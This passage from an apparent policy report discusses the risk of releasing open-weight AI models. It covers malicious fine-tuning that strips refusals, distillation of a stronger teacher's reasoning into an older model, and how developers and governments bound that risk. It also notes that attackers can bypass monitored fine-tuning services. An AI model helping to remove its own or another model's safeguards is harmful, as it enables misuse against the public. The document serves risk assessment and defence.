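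In this example, though, the new teacher is already above the danger level, so an attacker could use it directly. The score a released model can eventually reach therefore doesn't measure the risk its release adds. Releasing the older model adds the most risk when it has something the new teacher lacks. For example, the older model may have been trained on a dangerous branch of biology that the teacher's developer filtered out, while the teacher reasons much better. Neither model might be dangerous alone, but training the older model on the teacher's reasoning could produce one that is.

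### What developers and official bodies say

Some developers, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, treat worst-case testing and a comparison with already available models as enough to justify a release. The AI company Thinking Machines took a similar approach with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions stayed comparable to existing open-weight models on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

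That fine-tuning targeted refusals, so it mainly tested abilities the models already had and gives little evidence of what a company could teach them with new data and a large budget. The comparison with other public models is the stronger argument, because an attacker could spend the same budget on one of those instead. But models with equal scores today may not gain equally from fine-tuning, so a developer should ideally give the rival models the same extra training.

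AI developers generally accept in their safety frameworks that tests should match what attackers could do. Zhang surveyed the published frameworks of twelve developers in April 2026. Microsoft asks testers to extrapolate to the resources that attackers would have, and OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what attackers would try. Few frameworks are specific enough to provide an attacker's budget for calculating a bound. The most precise is from the coding company Magic, which describes a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer to "well-resourced" actors without giving a figure. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not described the attackers they worry about, even though they have the most need to.

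Tse and colleagues go further in allowing for growth after release. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and so has a stake in open release. It permits a full release only if the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original model and the modified versions others might make. They also say that estimates of this risk are less certain than they would be for a closed model, and that developers should periodically review whether a series of releases has changed what is safe to publish. If a released model turns out to be too dangerous, the only measures the framework can offer are those taken by others, such as hosting sites and defenders.

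Official bodies take a similar view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that assessing the worst case for open-weight models requires analysing the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by Tse and colleagues, says that training models to resist such fine-tuning is promising but hard to achieve robustly. It also warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up.

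Government evaluators have concentrated on what models can do when tested. For example, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, tested K3 between its launch by Moonshot on 16 July and the planned publication of its weights by 27 July. Unless they had earlier access, they would have had little time in those eleven days for a serious attempt to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and calls the risk from publishing the weights of a dangerous model persistent and irreversible.

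Others hold that no bound can last. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that outsiders can fine-tune a released model, combine it with other models, or build it into an agent with tools. This raises the question of whether anyone can still control the systems built around the model. The paper accepts open release for less capable systems but opposes it for the most capable ones. A laboratory may struggle to rule out danger even from a closed model. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

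Those who rely on worst-case tests don't claim that the results are permanent, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thinking Machines expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's "High" risk level, and that continuing to release models safely will probably require new approaches. The remaining dispute is over whether a temporary bound can justify an irreversible release. It is a reasonably good justification when equally capable models are already public, since attackers could probably have added to an old model whatever they later add to the new one. The justification is much weaker for a model that would become the strongest available for download, because its release would give everyone a better model to fine-tune and to use in training other models.

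For such a model, a developer can gather more evidence by widening access in steps. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to more users, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, proposes letting outsiders fine-tune a model on the provider's servers before anyone can download it. This could replace some of the assumed scores in a table like the one above with measured ones, but it would still miss attackers who avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights.
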